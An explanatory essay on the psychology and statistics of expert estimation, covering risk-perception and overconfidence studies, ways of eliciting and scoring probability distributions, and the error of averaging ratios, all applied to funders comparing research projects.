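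The students and the League members also made similar mistakes. After allowing for the general tendency to understate large ratios, the two groups' remaining errors correlated at 0.90, so averaging their estimates would have removed very little of that error. Both groups tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and floods, and to underestimate deaths from quiet ones, such as diabetes and asthma. The local newspaper's coverage was skewed the same way. Over 184 days it reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide killed more people.

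Warning people about the problem barely improved their estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group that vivid and well-publicised deaths seem more common than they are, and asked them to correct for this. The group's average estimate of the ratio of stroke deaths to botulism deaths was 135, compared with 106 without the warning and a true ratio of 102,000. In a second test, people saw the earlier group's wrong answers and tried to improve on them. With the warning, 53.8% of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52.4% without it.

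Paying some participants according to their accuracy did not help either, in three similar studies that Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) ran in Germany for *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*. In one study, people earned 4 cents for each right choice and lost 4 cents for each wrong one. The sums were small, but the result suggests that people lacked knowledge rather than effort.

### Why people did better with words

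Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the test with how often words appear in English and how many Americans work in various occupations.

| Subject | Largest true ratio | Slope | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of death, students | About 100,000 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Causes of death, League | About 100,000 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Occupations | 1,229 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Words | 6,126 | 1.03 | 0.90 |

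For words, the stated ratios were about twice the true ones throughout. So people are willing to write very large numbers, and their low answers about deaths must have another cause. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest exposure. People see thousands of words a day, meet a fair range of workers, and come across few deaths, most of them through the news.

The order of the questions may also have helped the word and occupation groups. The average answer for the first pair was 116 for words and 265 for occupations, but for deaths it was only 4.3 among the students and 18 among the League members. If people used their first answer as a guide to later ones, the word and occupation groups would have been readier to give large numbers. The form of the question probably matters too. An earlier experiment, in which people estimated the frequency of each word separately, found a slope of only 0.58,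 although the estimates correlated with the truth at 0.92.

Because of the first-question effect, an analyst who asks judges about research could lower every later answer by opening with a comparison that most of them would put at a ratio of 2. Giving each judge the questions in a different random order would at least prevent a single opening question from biasing all the judges in the same direction.

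### Judging certainty

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Knowing with Certainty*, also showed people pairs of causes of death, but asked for the odds that they had chosen the right one. Confidence and accuracy matched fairly well up to odds of about 3 to 1. Beyond that, confidence grew much faster than accuracy. People were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time at 1,000,000 to 1.

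Those success rates correspond to odds of 2.7 to 1 and 9 to 1. People's stated odds had risen by a factor of 10,000, while their actual odds of being right had risen by a factor of about 3.

One possible explanation is that people do not understand odds, so the researchers gave another group a 20-minute lecture on how odds relate to probabilities, with a chart for converting between them. The group still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when about 5 to 1 would have been right.

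Perhaps people were also writing large numbers without meaning them. To test this, the researchers offered a bet on every answer to which someone had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. The participant would pay $1 for each wrong answer, and would receive $1 each time a draw with a 2-in-102 chance came up. Anyone whose odds were accurate would break even or profit. Of 42 people, 39 agreed to play, and together they would have lost more than $140. When the researchers repeated the offer and played the game, 13 of 19 people accepted. They had been wrong on 12% of the answers, where accurate odds would have meant 2% at most. (The researchers did not keep the money.)

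Overconfidence mainly harms funders by leading them to check too little. If a judge gives odds of 100 to 1 that A is better than B and those odds are accurate, a thorough review would reverse the choice about once in 100 cases and might not be worth paying for. If the judge is right only 73% of the time at those odds, a review would reverse more than a quarter of the choices.

The figures depend on how hard the questions are. Many of the death pairs were close, and some misled almost everyone in the same way. A quiz full of such questions makes people look more overconfident than they are in ordinary life. Harvey (1997), reviewing research on confidence, accepts that unrepresentative questions were a problem but notes that some overconfidence remains after researchers correct for it. Choosing between strong grant applications is probably more like the hard quiz than like ordinary life.

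### Regression to the mean

The League members understated most large ratios, but their answers also contained errors in both directions, so it is often wrong for an analyst to raise a large ratio they state.

When many people make honest but noisy guesses, the highest ones partly reflect high true values and partly reflect upward errors. The true values behind those guesses will therefore be less extreme, on average, than the guesses. Likewise, if an analyst starts from the cases with the highest true values, the guesses about them will on average be less extreme than the truth. This is *regression to the mean*, and it occurs whenever two measures of the same thing are imperfectly correlated.

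The League's figures allow a rough calculation. The slope for predicting the stated ratio from the true one was 0.70, with a correlation of 0.75. The two slopes, one for each direction of prediction, must multiply to the square of the correlation. So the slope for predicting the truth from the stated ratio is

0.75² ÷ 0.70 = 0.80

Both slopes are below 1. Combining them with the average true ratio (24) and the average stated ratio (19) gives two different answers to two different questions:

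- If the true ratio is 3,000, the League will state about 550.
- If the League states 3,000, the true ratio is probably about 1,400.

Lichtenstein and colleagues did not report the second figure, which is calculated from their published results. It also comes from a straight line that fits badly at the high end. On eight pairs with a defined true ratio, the League's average answer was above 1,000. The geometric mean was about 5,500 for those eight answers and about 14,000 for the true ratios, so reducing the League's largest averages would have made them less accurate.

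The case for reducing a stated ratio is much stronger when it comes from a single judge. The League's answer averaged the answers of 77 people, which removed most of their individual noise. The median member's answers correlated with the truth at only 0.51. If a typical member's slope was also 0.70, the slope for predicting the truth from that member's answers is 0.51² ÷ 0.70 = 0.37. By the same method, when one member states a ratio of 3,000, the best estimate of the true ratio is about 160.

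A funder should therefore treat one expert's estimate of 3,000 very differently from an average of 3,000 across dozens of people. The figure of 160 applies only to these questions, because it depends on how noisy the judge's estimates are and on the typical ratio in the set. Both will be different for research projects.

### Noise or bias

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used the same reasoning to explain why people's judgements looked too cautious in studies that sorted them by the true probability, but too confident in studies that sorted them by stated confidence. Random error can produce both patterns, even when people's underlying beliefs are accurate.

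Hertwig and colleagues applied this argument to estimates of deaths. When they predicted people's estimates from the true numbers, people seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, as in 1978. When they predicted the true numbers from the estimates, the pattern reversed. A pattern that depends on the direction of prediction is weak evidence of a flaw in how people think. The variation between people's estimates also predicted how many would choose the wrong cause in each pair, with a correlation of 0.84.

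Noise does not explain all of the error. Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge that their two lines would have been mirror images if regression were the only cause, and they were not. The shared errors in the 1978 study are even harder to attribute to chance, because random errors by 111 students and 77 League members would mostly have cancelled out within each group, and what remained would not have correlated at 0.90 between the groups.

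It is also unclear whether noise can account for the extreme odds. If both beliefs and errors follow bell curves on the scale of log odds, errors would have to make up roughly three quarters of the variation in people's answers for "100 to 1" to correspond to 73%. Harvey objects that those who treat overconfidence as a by-product of noise use "overconfidence" for something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev (2015) take a middle position, arguing that two sources of error can together explain why people seem to give rare events too much weight in some tasks and too little in others.

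A funder can reduce noise by adding judges or by asking the same judge again after enough time to forget the first answer, but only outside information can reveal a bias that the judges share.

### Very small probabilities and very large numbers

Estimates of research value often include a very small probability, such as the chance that a project prevents a catastrophe. Changing that probability by a factor of 1,000 changes the project's expected value by the same factor, so how an analyst asks for the probability can matter more than anything else in the estimate.

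As part of the work behind *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of about 2%. Others saw examples of unlikely events with their odds, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 30 million.

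The two medians differ by a factor of 600,000. Both formats influence the answer. A person asked for a percentage may think of 1% as the smallest sensible answer, and a person who has just read about lightning may look for a number of similar size. The test shows that many people had no stable estimate to report. A funder who needs such a probability should ask for it in both formats and treat a large gap between the answers as a sign that the judge has no usable estimate.

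Words such as "million" and "billion" cause a related problem. David Landy and colleagues asked adults to place large numbers on a linear number line, such as one from 1 thousand to 1 billion. One million belongs almost at the left end, a thousandth of the way along. About half placed the numbers well. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* reports that about 35% gave the thousands and the millions separate stretches of about equal length, and spaced numbers evenly within each. This put 1 million near the middle of the line, where 500 million belongs.

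Someone who thinks this way can compare 2 million with 8 million accurately and still badly underestimate the difference between 8 million and 2 billion. If a judge's reasoning depends on the number of readers, users or dollars, the analyst should write out the figures and do the division, so that the judge only has to supply the parts of the comparison that no one can look up.

Vul, Barner and Sullivan (2013), in *Slow drift of individuals' magnitude-to-number mapping*, found that adults' numerical estimates were accurate for small quantities and systematically off for large ones, and that each person's way of converting quantity into number drifted slowly over time. If the same happens when people estimate the value of research projects, a "50" at the start of a long session may not mean the same as a "50" at the end. Repeating a few early questions later in the session would show whether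 a person's use of numbers has changed.

### From deaths to research projects

Deaths are easier to judge than research value in one important way, because everyone agrees on what counts as a death. Some of Sempere's researchers were unsure what "value" meant, so estimates of research value have this problem in addition to all those found in the death studies.

Experts might make up for this by knowing more, though the League members' results offer only modest support for that. They chose the right cause more often than the students (77% against 71%), but their ratios were closer to the truth on only 62 of 106 pairs, which could have been chance. However, they were well-informed citizens rather than specialists, and an epidemiologist, who has seen the death statistics, would surely have done better than either group. No specialist in AI safety has seen comparable statistics on how much good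 past projects did.

People did best with words, which they meet constantly, and worst with deaths, which they mostly hear about. Judging research value seems more like judging deaths, because a grantmaker sees many proposals but seldom learns what difference a finished project made, and hears most about the projects that attract attention. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the biases they found would also affect judgements about hazards with no good statistics, and might be larger for those hazards. They had no data on this, and such data are hard to get because there are no good statistics to check the judgements against.

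The direction of the error may not carry over to judgments of research. The slope ranged from 0.57 for deaths to 1.03 for words, so nobody can say whether judges of research understate large ratios, overstate them or get them about right. Applying the League's equation to a list of grants would be a mistake, and so would assuming that Leech's range was too wide merely because a narrower one sounds more sensible.

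Analysts can partly check judges' accuracy by including some ratios that can be calculated from known counts. Deep Funding's jurors, whose median multiplier was 5, could also have estimated the ratio of two libraries' downloads, and researchers could estimate ratios of citations or readers. This would identify judges who write 10 whenever they mean "a lot", and would show how noisy each judge's estimates are. A judge who estimates these ratios well could still be wrong about value, since a judge can know how many people read a paper without knowing whether it helped them.

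In the German studies, Hertwig and colleagues asked people how many deaths from each cause they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. For the mixed set of causes, these counts correlated with the national figures at 0.87, while press mentions correlated at only 0.43. A grantmaker could likewise count the researchers they know who have used a tool or changed their plans because of a paper, and give less weight to how often they have heard either praised. This would work less well than it does for deaths, because the people a grantmaker knows tend to work in the same few fields and read the same things.

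## Single numbers or probability distributions

A judge who says that a project is worth about 50 times the reference item could mean that it is almost certain to be worth that much, or that it is likely to achieve nothing but has a small chance of being worth hundreds of times the reference item. A probability distribution distinguishes the two cases, and a funder may want to treat them differently even if their expected values are equal.

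Suppose a funder can support only one of two projects that cost the same, and the first is certain to be worth 60 units. If the second is certain to be worth 53, the funder should choose the first without further research. If the second instead has an 80% chance of being worth nothing and a 20% chance of being worth 266 on average, its expected value is still 53. But a review that revealed in advance whether the second project would work would raise the funder's expected value from 60 to 0.2 × 266 + 0.8 × 60 = 101. The review would therefore be worth up to 41 units, which the funder could not calculate from the single number 53.

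### How to collect a distribution

The analyst can ask for *quantiles*, usually three. The judge gives a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a middle value equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth is above it.

Asking for a range is quicker. In Sempere's grants trial, judges typed two numbers, and the software treated them as the ends of a 90% interval of a log-normal distribution. A judge who writes "1 to 100" therefore gets a median of 10, even if their own median is 3.

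The judge can also place chips in bins. With 20 chips, each stands for a 5% chance, and the bins might be "nothing", "up to 1", "1 to 10" and so on by factors of ten. This method doesn't require judges to understand percentiles, and it allows distributions with two humps. But chips are too coarse for rare outcomes. If a project has a 1% chance of being worth over 1,000, the judge has to ignore that chance or overstate it fivefold.

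For projects that may achieve nothing, the analyst can ask how likely the project is to have no value and what the range is if it has some, then combine the answers into a *mixture*. A third question can cover the chance of harm, which a log-normal range cannot represent.

### A project that will probably achieve nothing

Suppose a judge gives a project an 80% chance of having no value and a 20% chance of having a value that follows a log-normal distribution with a 90% interval of 10 to 1,000.

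1. If the project succeeds, its median value is √(10 × 1,000) = 100, and its mean is 2.66 times that, or 266.
2. The mean of the whole mixture is 0.2 × 266 = 53.
3. The median of the mixture is 0, because the project fails more than half the time.
4. The best 5% of all outcomes are the best quarter of the successes, which start at 257.

A judge who has to put all this into one log-normal range has to invent a small number for the bottom, because a log-normal value can't be zero. The table shows three choices for that number, with the top of the range kept at 257.

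| Description | Median | Mean | Chance of being worth less than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0 | 53 | 80% |
| Log-normal, 1 to 257 | 16 | 67 | 5% |
| Log-normal, 0.01 to 257 | 1.6 | 188 | 44% |
| Log-normal, 0.0001 to 257 | 0.16 | 3,800 | 66% |

Lowering the bottom of the range to express pessimism reduces the median, but it also stretches the upper tail. The most pessimistic range therefore gives the highest expected value, about 70 times too high. No log-normal distribution with a mean of 53 can have a 95th percentile above 206, so none can match both the mean and the 95th percentile of the mixture.

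### The value that will occur, or its expected value

Even a judge who understands distributions may not know whether the range should describe the expected value or the value that will occur. Suppose the judge of this project is unsure whether the chance of success is 10% or 40%. The expected value could then be anywhere from 27 to 107, while a reasonable range for the value that will occur is 0 to 257.

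The range for the expected value shows how much the estimate could change with more evidence about the chance of success. The range for the value itself also reflects luck, which no review can remove before the project begins. The project will probably do no good, but an analyst who mistakes "27 to 107" for the range of outcomes will conclude that it is almost sure to do some.

The judges in Sempere's grants experiment were comparing effects on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Such an effect is a change in a probability, so the judges were giving a probability distribution over a probability. A commenter asked how to handle this if someone thinks a research direction has an 80% chance of being useless and a 20% chance of being relevant. They could multiply their whole range by 0.2, or give a much wider range with most of the probability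 near zero.

Sempere answered that a judge should use a mixture to describe the possible impact and its mean to estimate the expected value. That is correct, but he did not remember telling the judges which of the two he wanted.

The commenter also suggested a better question to ask before making a grant: "what will be your ex post point estimate of the value of this grant?" This specifies what the range covers, and the judge can later check whether the later estimate fell inside it. But it makes the judge's future opinion the standard, so a judge who never changes their mind will look perfectly calibrated. Gooen thought readers might care more about what a council of judges would conclude. That would be harder to predict, and a judge couldn't make the prediction come true just by refusing to change their mind.

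### Ranges are usually too narrow

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?* that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth only about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and university students about the technology industry and about the students' university. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but also narrower. These two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

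*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. If a judge's range for a ratio were that much too narrow on a logarithmic scale, "10 to 100" should have been about "2 to 560". The median would still be 32, but the mean would rise from 40 to 146. A judge whose range is too narrow will therefore understate the expected value, even if the median is right.

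The form of the question changes the result. Soll and Klayman compared asking for an 80% range with asking separately for a value that was 90% likely to be too low and one that was 90% likely to be too high. The two are mathematically equivalent, but separate questions may lead people to search their memory twice. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, had people assign probabilities to bins that covered every possible answer. *How To Survey Confidence*, a blog post, quotes a study in which experts gave a low value, a high value and a best guess, then said how confident they were in the range.

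| Source | Form of question | Intended hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soll and Klayman | One range | 80% | 39% |
| Soll and Klayman | Two separate limits | 80% | 57% |
| Haran and colleagues, first experiment | One range | 90% | 74% |
| Haran and colleagues, first experiment | Two separate limits | 90% | 74% |
| Haran and colleagues, first experiment | Bins | 90% | 88% |
| Haran and colleagues, second experiment | One range | 90% | 29% |
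| Haran and colleagues, second experiment | Bins | 90% | 74% |
| *How To Survey Confidence* | Limits, best guess, then confidence | 80% | 68% |

Bins did best in the first two of Haran and colleagues' three experiments, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. All 103 people in the first experiment predicted the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead, and the true values were all between 67°F and 73°F, so the experiment came close to testing a single question. In the second experiment, the bins were 5, 10 or 20 degrees wide, and the width of people's ranges varied with the layout. A judge of research would probably give a wider range if each bin spanned a factor of ten than if each spanned a factor of two.

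In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023), Hu and Simmons suspected that people put probability in bins merely because the bins are there. In two of their ten studies, they asked some people to mark which outcomes were possible before assigning probabilities. More than 60% of them then gave some probability to outcomes they had not marked as possible.

To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence with the same questions, whether or not they had filled in bins. Filling in bins usually increased overconfidence slightly, although they had expected it to do the opposite. In the two studies with the marking step, people who marked the possible outcomes and then filled in bins rated their predictions about 5 percentage points more likely to be right than people who did neither. Most people had concentrated probability around their original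 guess, and seeing this seems to have reassured them. The participants were members of the public predicting things like football scores, so experts may behave differently.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Bins tend to produce a wider distribution and to leave the judge more confident. A funder who uses bins should therefore work from the distribution itself, and ask about the judge's overall confidence before the judge fills in the bins.

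People are better at evaluating a range than at producing one. Haran and colleagues describe a method by Winman, Hansson and Juslin that takes advantage of this. The analyst shows the judge a range, asks how likely it is to contain the true value, and widens or narrows it until the judge's answer reaches the intended probability. The method reduced overconfidence, but people went back to narrow ranges when they had to produce their own again.

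Widening everyone's ranges by a fixed factor would be simpler, but the hit rates in the table indicate that the right factor for one set of questions would be badly wrong for another. One contributor to *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a blog discussion, likewise concluded from the research that no mathematical fix will work consistently.

### Testing experts on known quantities

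An analyst can test each expert instead of applying one correction to everybody. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, called the *classical model*, for fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology.

1. Each expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and for a set of calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.
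2. The analyst counts how many true answers fall below the expert's 5th percentile, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, and above the 95th. The proportions should be about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
3. The information score rewards experts whose distributions are concentrated, compared with a flat distribution over the whole range of the panel's answers.
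4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a threshold, and averages the distributions using these weights.

Suppose two experts answer 20 calibration questions. The first expert's counts in the four intervals are 2, 8, 9 and 1, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The second expert's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives a score of 0.00014. Half the true answers fell outside the second expert's 90% ranges, as is typical of the overconfidence studies. The first score is about 6,000 times the second. Information scores usually differ by far less, so the second expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

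For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the classical model measures information on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the panel's answers run from 1 to 100,000, one expert says "10 to 100", and another says "1,000 to 10,000". On an ordinary scale, the first expert's range is a hundredth as wide as the second's and seems far more informative. On a logarithmic scale, each covers one fifth of the panel's range. An ordinary scale would therefore give experts higher information scores for giving low numbers.

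In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 calibration questions from their own fields. They compared three ways of combining a panel's answers into a single prediction. Averaging the experts' medians did worst. Averaging their whole distributions with equal weights, then taking the median of the result, improved on that by 46%. Weighting the experts by performance instead raised the improvement to 65%.

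This is the best evidence that distributions are useful even to someone who wants only one number. But some of the benefit probably comes from avoiding arithmetic averages of very unequal medians. If three experts have medians of 10, 10 and 10,000, and each is uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, the average median is 3,340, while the median of their combined distribution is 26. A geometric mean of the medians would give 100 without requiring distributions. The experts in the comparison had also all given percentiles, so it can't show whether people make better central estimates when they are asked for a distribution.

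Funders can copy the test only in part, because questions about research value have no known answers. Weighting judges by how well they estimate downloads or citations assumes that this skill carries over to estimating value.

### Whether distributions repay the effort

Moss doubts that asking for distributions is worthwhile when people compare items in pairs, mainly because of the mental effort. He proposes instead asking for single numbers on overlapping pairs and estimating the uncertainty from how much the answers conflict. He also suggests letting each item have its own level of noise, so that one can see from the answers which items are hardest to judge.

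If judges give distributions, Moss would use *weighted least squares*. The analyst divides each gap between an answer and the fitted scale by that answer's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, and squares the result. For example, a judge might first put a ratio at 10, with a range of 5 to 20, and later at 100, with a range of 10 to 1,000. On the logarithmic scale, the second range is 3.3 times as wide, so the first answer gets 11 times the weight. The combined estimate is 12, whereas equal weights would give 32. The weighting improves the estimate if the judge knew more the first time, but makes it worse if the judge was only overconfident.

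The main objection to relying on single numbers is that disagreement between a judge's answers doesn't measure the judge's uncertainty about the world. A judge could value the project with an 80% chance of failure at exactly 53 every time and still have almost no idea what it will achieve. Distributions express that uncertainty, but a judge can still be inconsistent, giving one range today and a completely different one tomorrow. In Sempere's grants trial, many of the ranges that the same person gave by two methods did not overlap.

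The commenter who raised the problem of expected value thought Sempere should have asked only for single estimates of it. Distributions took longer to give and analyse, and they led to mistakes. One published range was listed as 250 to 320 with a median of 35, on a scale that was supposed to add up to 100. Another participant had little intuition for how several log-normal ranges would combine, and found that their best guesses did not match their ranges well.

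Sempere replied that distributions let people calculate the value of further information, reveal disagreements that single numbers hide, and can change the conclusion. As an example, his post gave a rough estimate of how much the Oxford grant on the global politics of AI had reduced existential risk. He multiplied the chance that human-level AI arrives before 2030, the chance it is built in Britain, the chance DeepMind builds it, and the amount by which the Oxford group improves the odds of a good outcome. He reported 0.081% using single numbers and 0.52% using ranges, about six times as much.

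The sixfold increase appears to be an arithmetic error. The single numbers (12%, 30%, 90% and 5 percentage points) multiply to 0.16%, and Sempere seems to have halved this by also including the initial 50% chance of a good outcome. The means of his ranges multiply to about 0.05%, so the estimate fell by a factor of about 3, mainly because he changed his mind about the last input while writing a range for it. This still supports using ranges, but the benefit came from reconsidering a doubtful input.

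A sensible compromise is to use single numbers for most comparisons and collect distributions only for projects that are close to being funded or might be worth nothing, because in those cases the shape of the uncertainty can change a decision.

### Scoring a distribution

A *scoring rule* turns a distribution and the actual outcome into a single number. A rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

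The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Suppose one judge expects a ratio of 10 to 1,000 and another expects 1 to 10,000. If the ratio turns out to be 150, the first judge gave it 1.9 times as much density as the second and scores 0.7 higher. If it turns out to be 2,000, the second judge gave it 2.8 times as much density as the first and scores 1.0 higher.

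The logarithmic score falls to minus infinity if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of zero. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* reports that the FluSight influenza forecasting challenge cut the score off at −10 for this reason, so the score was no longer proper.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is more forgiving. It measures the distance between the forecast and the outcome:

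CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the value is at most x, y is the true value, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x ≥ y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error. If judges give only percentiles, the analyst can use the weighted interval score. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains that this score approaches the CRPS as the number of intervals grows.

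The CRPS works poorly for relative values on an ordinary scale. A judge who says 100 when the truth is 10 has an error of 90, and a judge who says 9,000 when the truth is 10,000 has an error of 1,000. The second estimate is far better as a ratio, but its score is 11 times worse. If the analyst takes natural logarithms first, the errors are 2.3 and 0.1.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) tested this change on seven models that predicted COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. For any one forecast, the two scales usually ranked the models similarly. But the change considerably altered rankings based on scores averaged over many places and dates, because places with large numbers no longer dominated the average. The forecast that combined several models was the best on both scales.

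The analyst has to take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of the finished score instead makes it improper, and in their example overconfident models scored best. The choice of scale doesn't matter for the logarithmic score, because the difference between two forecasters' scores is the same on both scales. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that the CRPS can reverse its ranking of two wind speed forecasts when an analyst converts them to wind power, although the information in them is unchanged.

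Projects worth nothing cause a further problem, because zero has no logarithm. The usual solution is to add a small constant to every value. Predicting 100 for a project worth nothing is then an error of 4.6 if the constant is 1, but 11.5 if it is 0.001. The smaller the constant, the more the average score depends on spotting failures rather than on judging the big successes, so the funder has to decide which matters more.

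### What scores cannot check

A funder's expected value may depend mostly on the upper tail, the part of a distribution that scoring rules test worst. Suppose a judge takes an accurate forecast and adds a 1-in-10,000 chance that the project is worth 10 million. This raises the expected value by about 1,000. As long as the extreme outcome doesn't occur, the judge's logarithmic score falls by only 0.0001 per forecast, far too little to notice.

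Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that essentially every proper scoring rule has this weakness. If you mix a small enough amount of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one, the expected score will be as close as you like to the best possible, but the mixture will still have the heavier kind of tail. Giving extra weight to large outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that using a whole class of scoring rules doesn't either.

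The result concerns the tail's limiting behaviour, and Brehmer and Strokorb note that practical users often need something less extreme, such as a high percentile. A funder can still test whether values above a judge's 95th percentile occur about 5% of the time. Allen and colleagues propose checking whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as forecast, and by the amounts forecast.

These checks need many large outcomes, but funders see few. If a funder correctly forecasts that each of 300 grants has a 1% chance of being worth more than 1,000, it should expect three such successes but still has about a 20% chance of seeing one or none. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise warns that evaluating rare events can take large samples even when suitable scores exist. Most funders will have to assess a very high upper limit by the judge's reasons for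 it, because the judge's past scores will provide almost no evidence about that part of the range.

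## Comparing two quantities that are both uncertain

If a funder is unsure what either of two projects is worth, averaging the possible ratios of their values can make each project look better than the other, depending on which project's value is the denominator.

Suppose project B is equally likely to be worth 10 times as much as project A or a tenth as much. The average of B/A is (10 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 5.05, and by symmetry the average of A/B is also 5.05. Each average seems to favour the project in its numerator, so a funder who relied on both would pay to swap A for B and then pay again to swap back.

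### Why the ranking needs a common unit

The two ratios don't show how much is at stake in each case. The table gives three sets of values, in an arbitrary common unit, that all fit the judge's statement.

| Item with a fixed value | If B is worth 10 times A | If B is worth a tenth of A | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A = 10, B = 100 | A = 10, B = 1 | 10 | 50.5 |
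| B | A = 1, B = 10 | A = 100, B = 10 | 50.5 | 10 |
| Neither | A = 1, B = 10 | A = 10, B = 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If one option is a routine survey of known value and the other is a gamble on a new method, the gamble is the better choice. The first row applies when A is the survey. If A and B are rival approaches and exactly one of them will work, the funder has no reason to prefer either.

For projects that cost the same, the funder should divide the expected value of B by the expected value of A, with both in the same unit. Choosing B instead of A changes the expected result by E[B] − E[A], and as long as E[A] is positive, this is a gain whenever E[B]/E[A] is above 1. The ratio of expected values is also an average of the possible ratios, but one that weights each ratio by A's value in that case:

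E[B]/E[A] = E[(B/A) × A] / E[A]

In the last row, A is worth ten times as much when B/A is 0.1 as when it is 10, so the ratio of 0.1 gets ten times the weight and the weighted average is 1. A plain average is correct only if A's value is uncorrelated with the ratio, as it is when A's value is known. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in every row, which avoids the contradiction but is wrong for the first two rows.

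Health economists faced the same choice when estimating the cost of adding a year of healthy life. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, compared averaging the possible ratios of cost to effect with dividing the average cost by the average effect. They showed that dividing the averages follows from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis, and that averaging the ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices.

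Suppose one $1,000 programme is equally likely to add 1 or 10 years of healthy life, and another is certain to add 3. The first programme's cost per year averages ($1,000 + $100) ÷ 2 = $550, while the second's is $333. Yet $100,000 spent on programmes like the first would buy about 550 years, compared with 300 for programmes like the second.

The mistake also occurs in practice. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* lists three estimates that depend on the method. The two methods give 54 and 31 in one case and 19 and 12 in another, and in the third they differ by an order of magnitude. The gap can be even larger for projects with a very small chance of a huge effect. Analysts can often avoid the problem by calculating effect per dollar instead of dollars per effect, because they usually know the cost much better than the effect.

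### The size of the error for log-normal values

Suppose ln X follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

1. The mean of X is exp(μ + σ²/2), so 1/E[X] = exp(−μ − σ²/2).
2. The logarithm of 1/X is −ln X, which follows a bell curve with mean −μ and the same σ. So E[1/X] = exp(−μ + σ²/2).
3. Dividing the second result by the first gives exp(σ²). E[1/X] is therefore exp(σ²) times as large as 1/E[X].

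If a judge says that B is worth 1 to 100 times as much as A, and we treat that range as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, the standard deviation of ln(B/A), σ, is 1.40. The mean of B/A is then 27. The reciprocal of that mean is 0.038, but the mean of A/B is 0.27, which is 7.1 times as large. For a range of 1 to 10,000, the mean of A/B is about 2,500 times the reciprocal of the mean of B/A.

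The same algebra shows where the error comes from when A and B are both log-normal in a common unit. The average of B/A is then too high by a factor of

exp(σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_B)

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two logarithms and ρ is the correlation between them. If A and B are independent, the factor is exp(σ_A²), so only uncertainty about the item in the denominator matters. B can be as uncertain as you like without distorting the average.

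### The two-envelopes problem

Philosophers have debated this mistake for decades as the *two-envelopes problem*. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and you pick one without looking inside. Call the amount in your envelope x. The other envelope is equally likely to hold 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so it seems you should switch. But after switching, you could use the same argument to justify switching back.

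Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, distinguishes several versions of the argument. In one, x is a unit of measurement equal to the amount in your envelope. If A is the amount in your envelope and B is the amount in the other, the average of B/A is correctly given as 1.25, but the rule that you should switch whenever this average is above 1 is mistaken. If the envelopes hold $50 and $100, x is $50 when switching would double your money and $100 when it would halve it, so you would gain or lose the same $50.

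In another version, x is the actual amount in your envelope. The figure of 1.25 is again correct, but it leaves out your uncertainty about x, which matters to the decision. A judge who sets a reference item's value to 1 can leave out uncertainty about that value in the same way.

You can sometimes safely use a unit whose value varies. Ackermans proves that you can divide both values by a quantity Z if you can split the possibilities into cases so that both ratios are constant within each case and Z has the same nonzero expected value in every case. The total in the two envelopes meets these conditions if its expected value is finite. Your envelope holds either one third or two thirds of the total, so each envelope holds half of it on average. The amount in your own envelope does not meet the conditions, because you should expect it to be larger in the case where you picked the fuller envelope.

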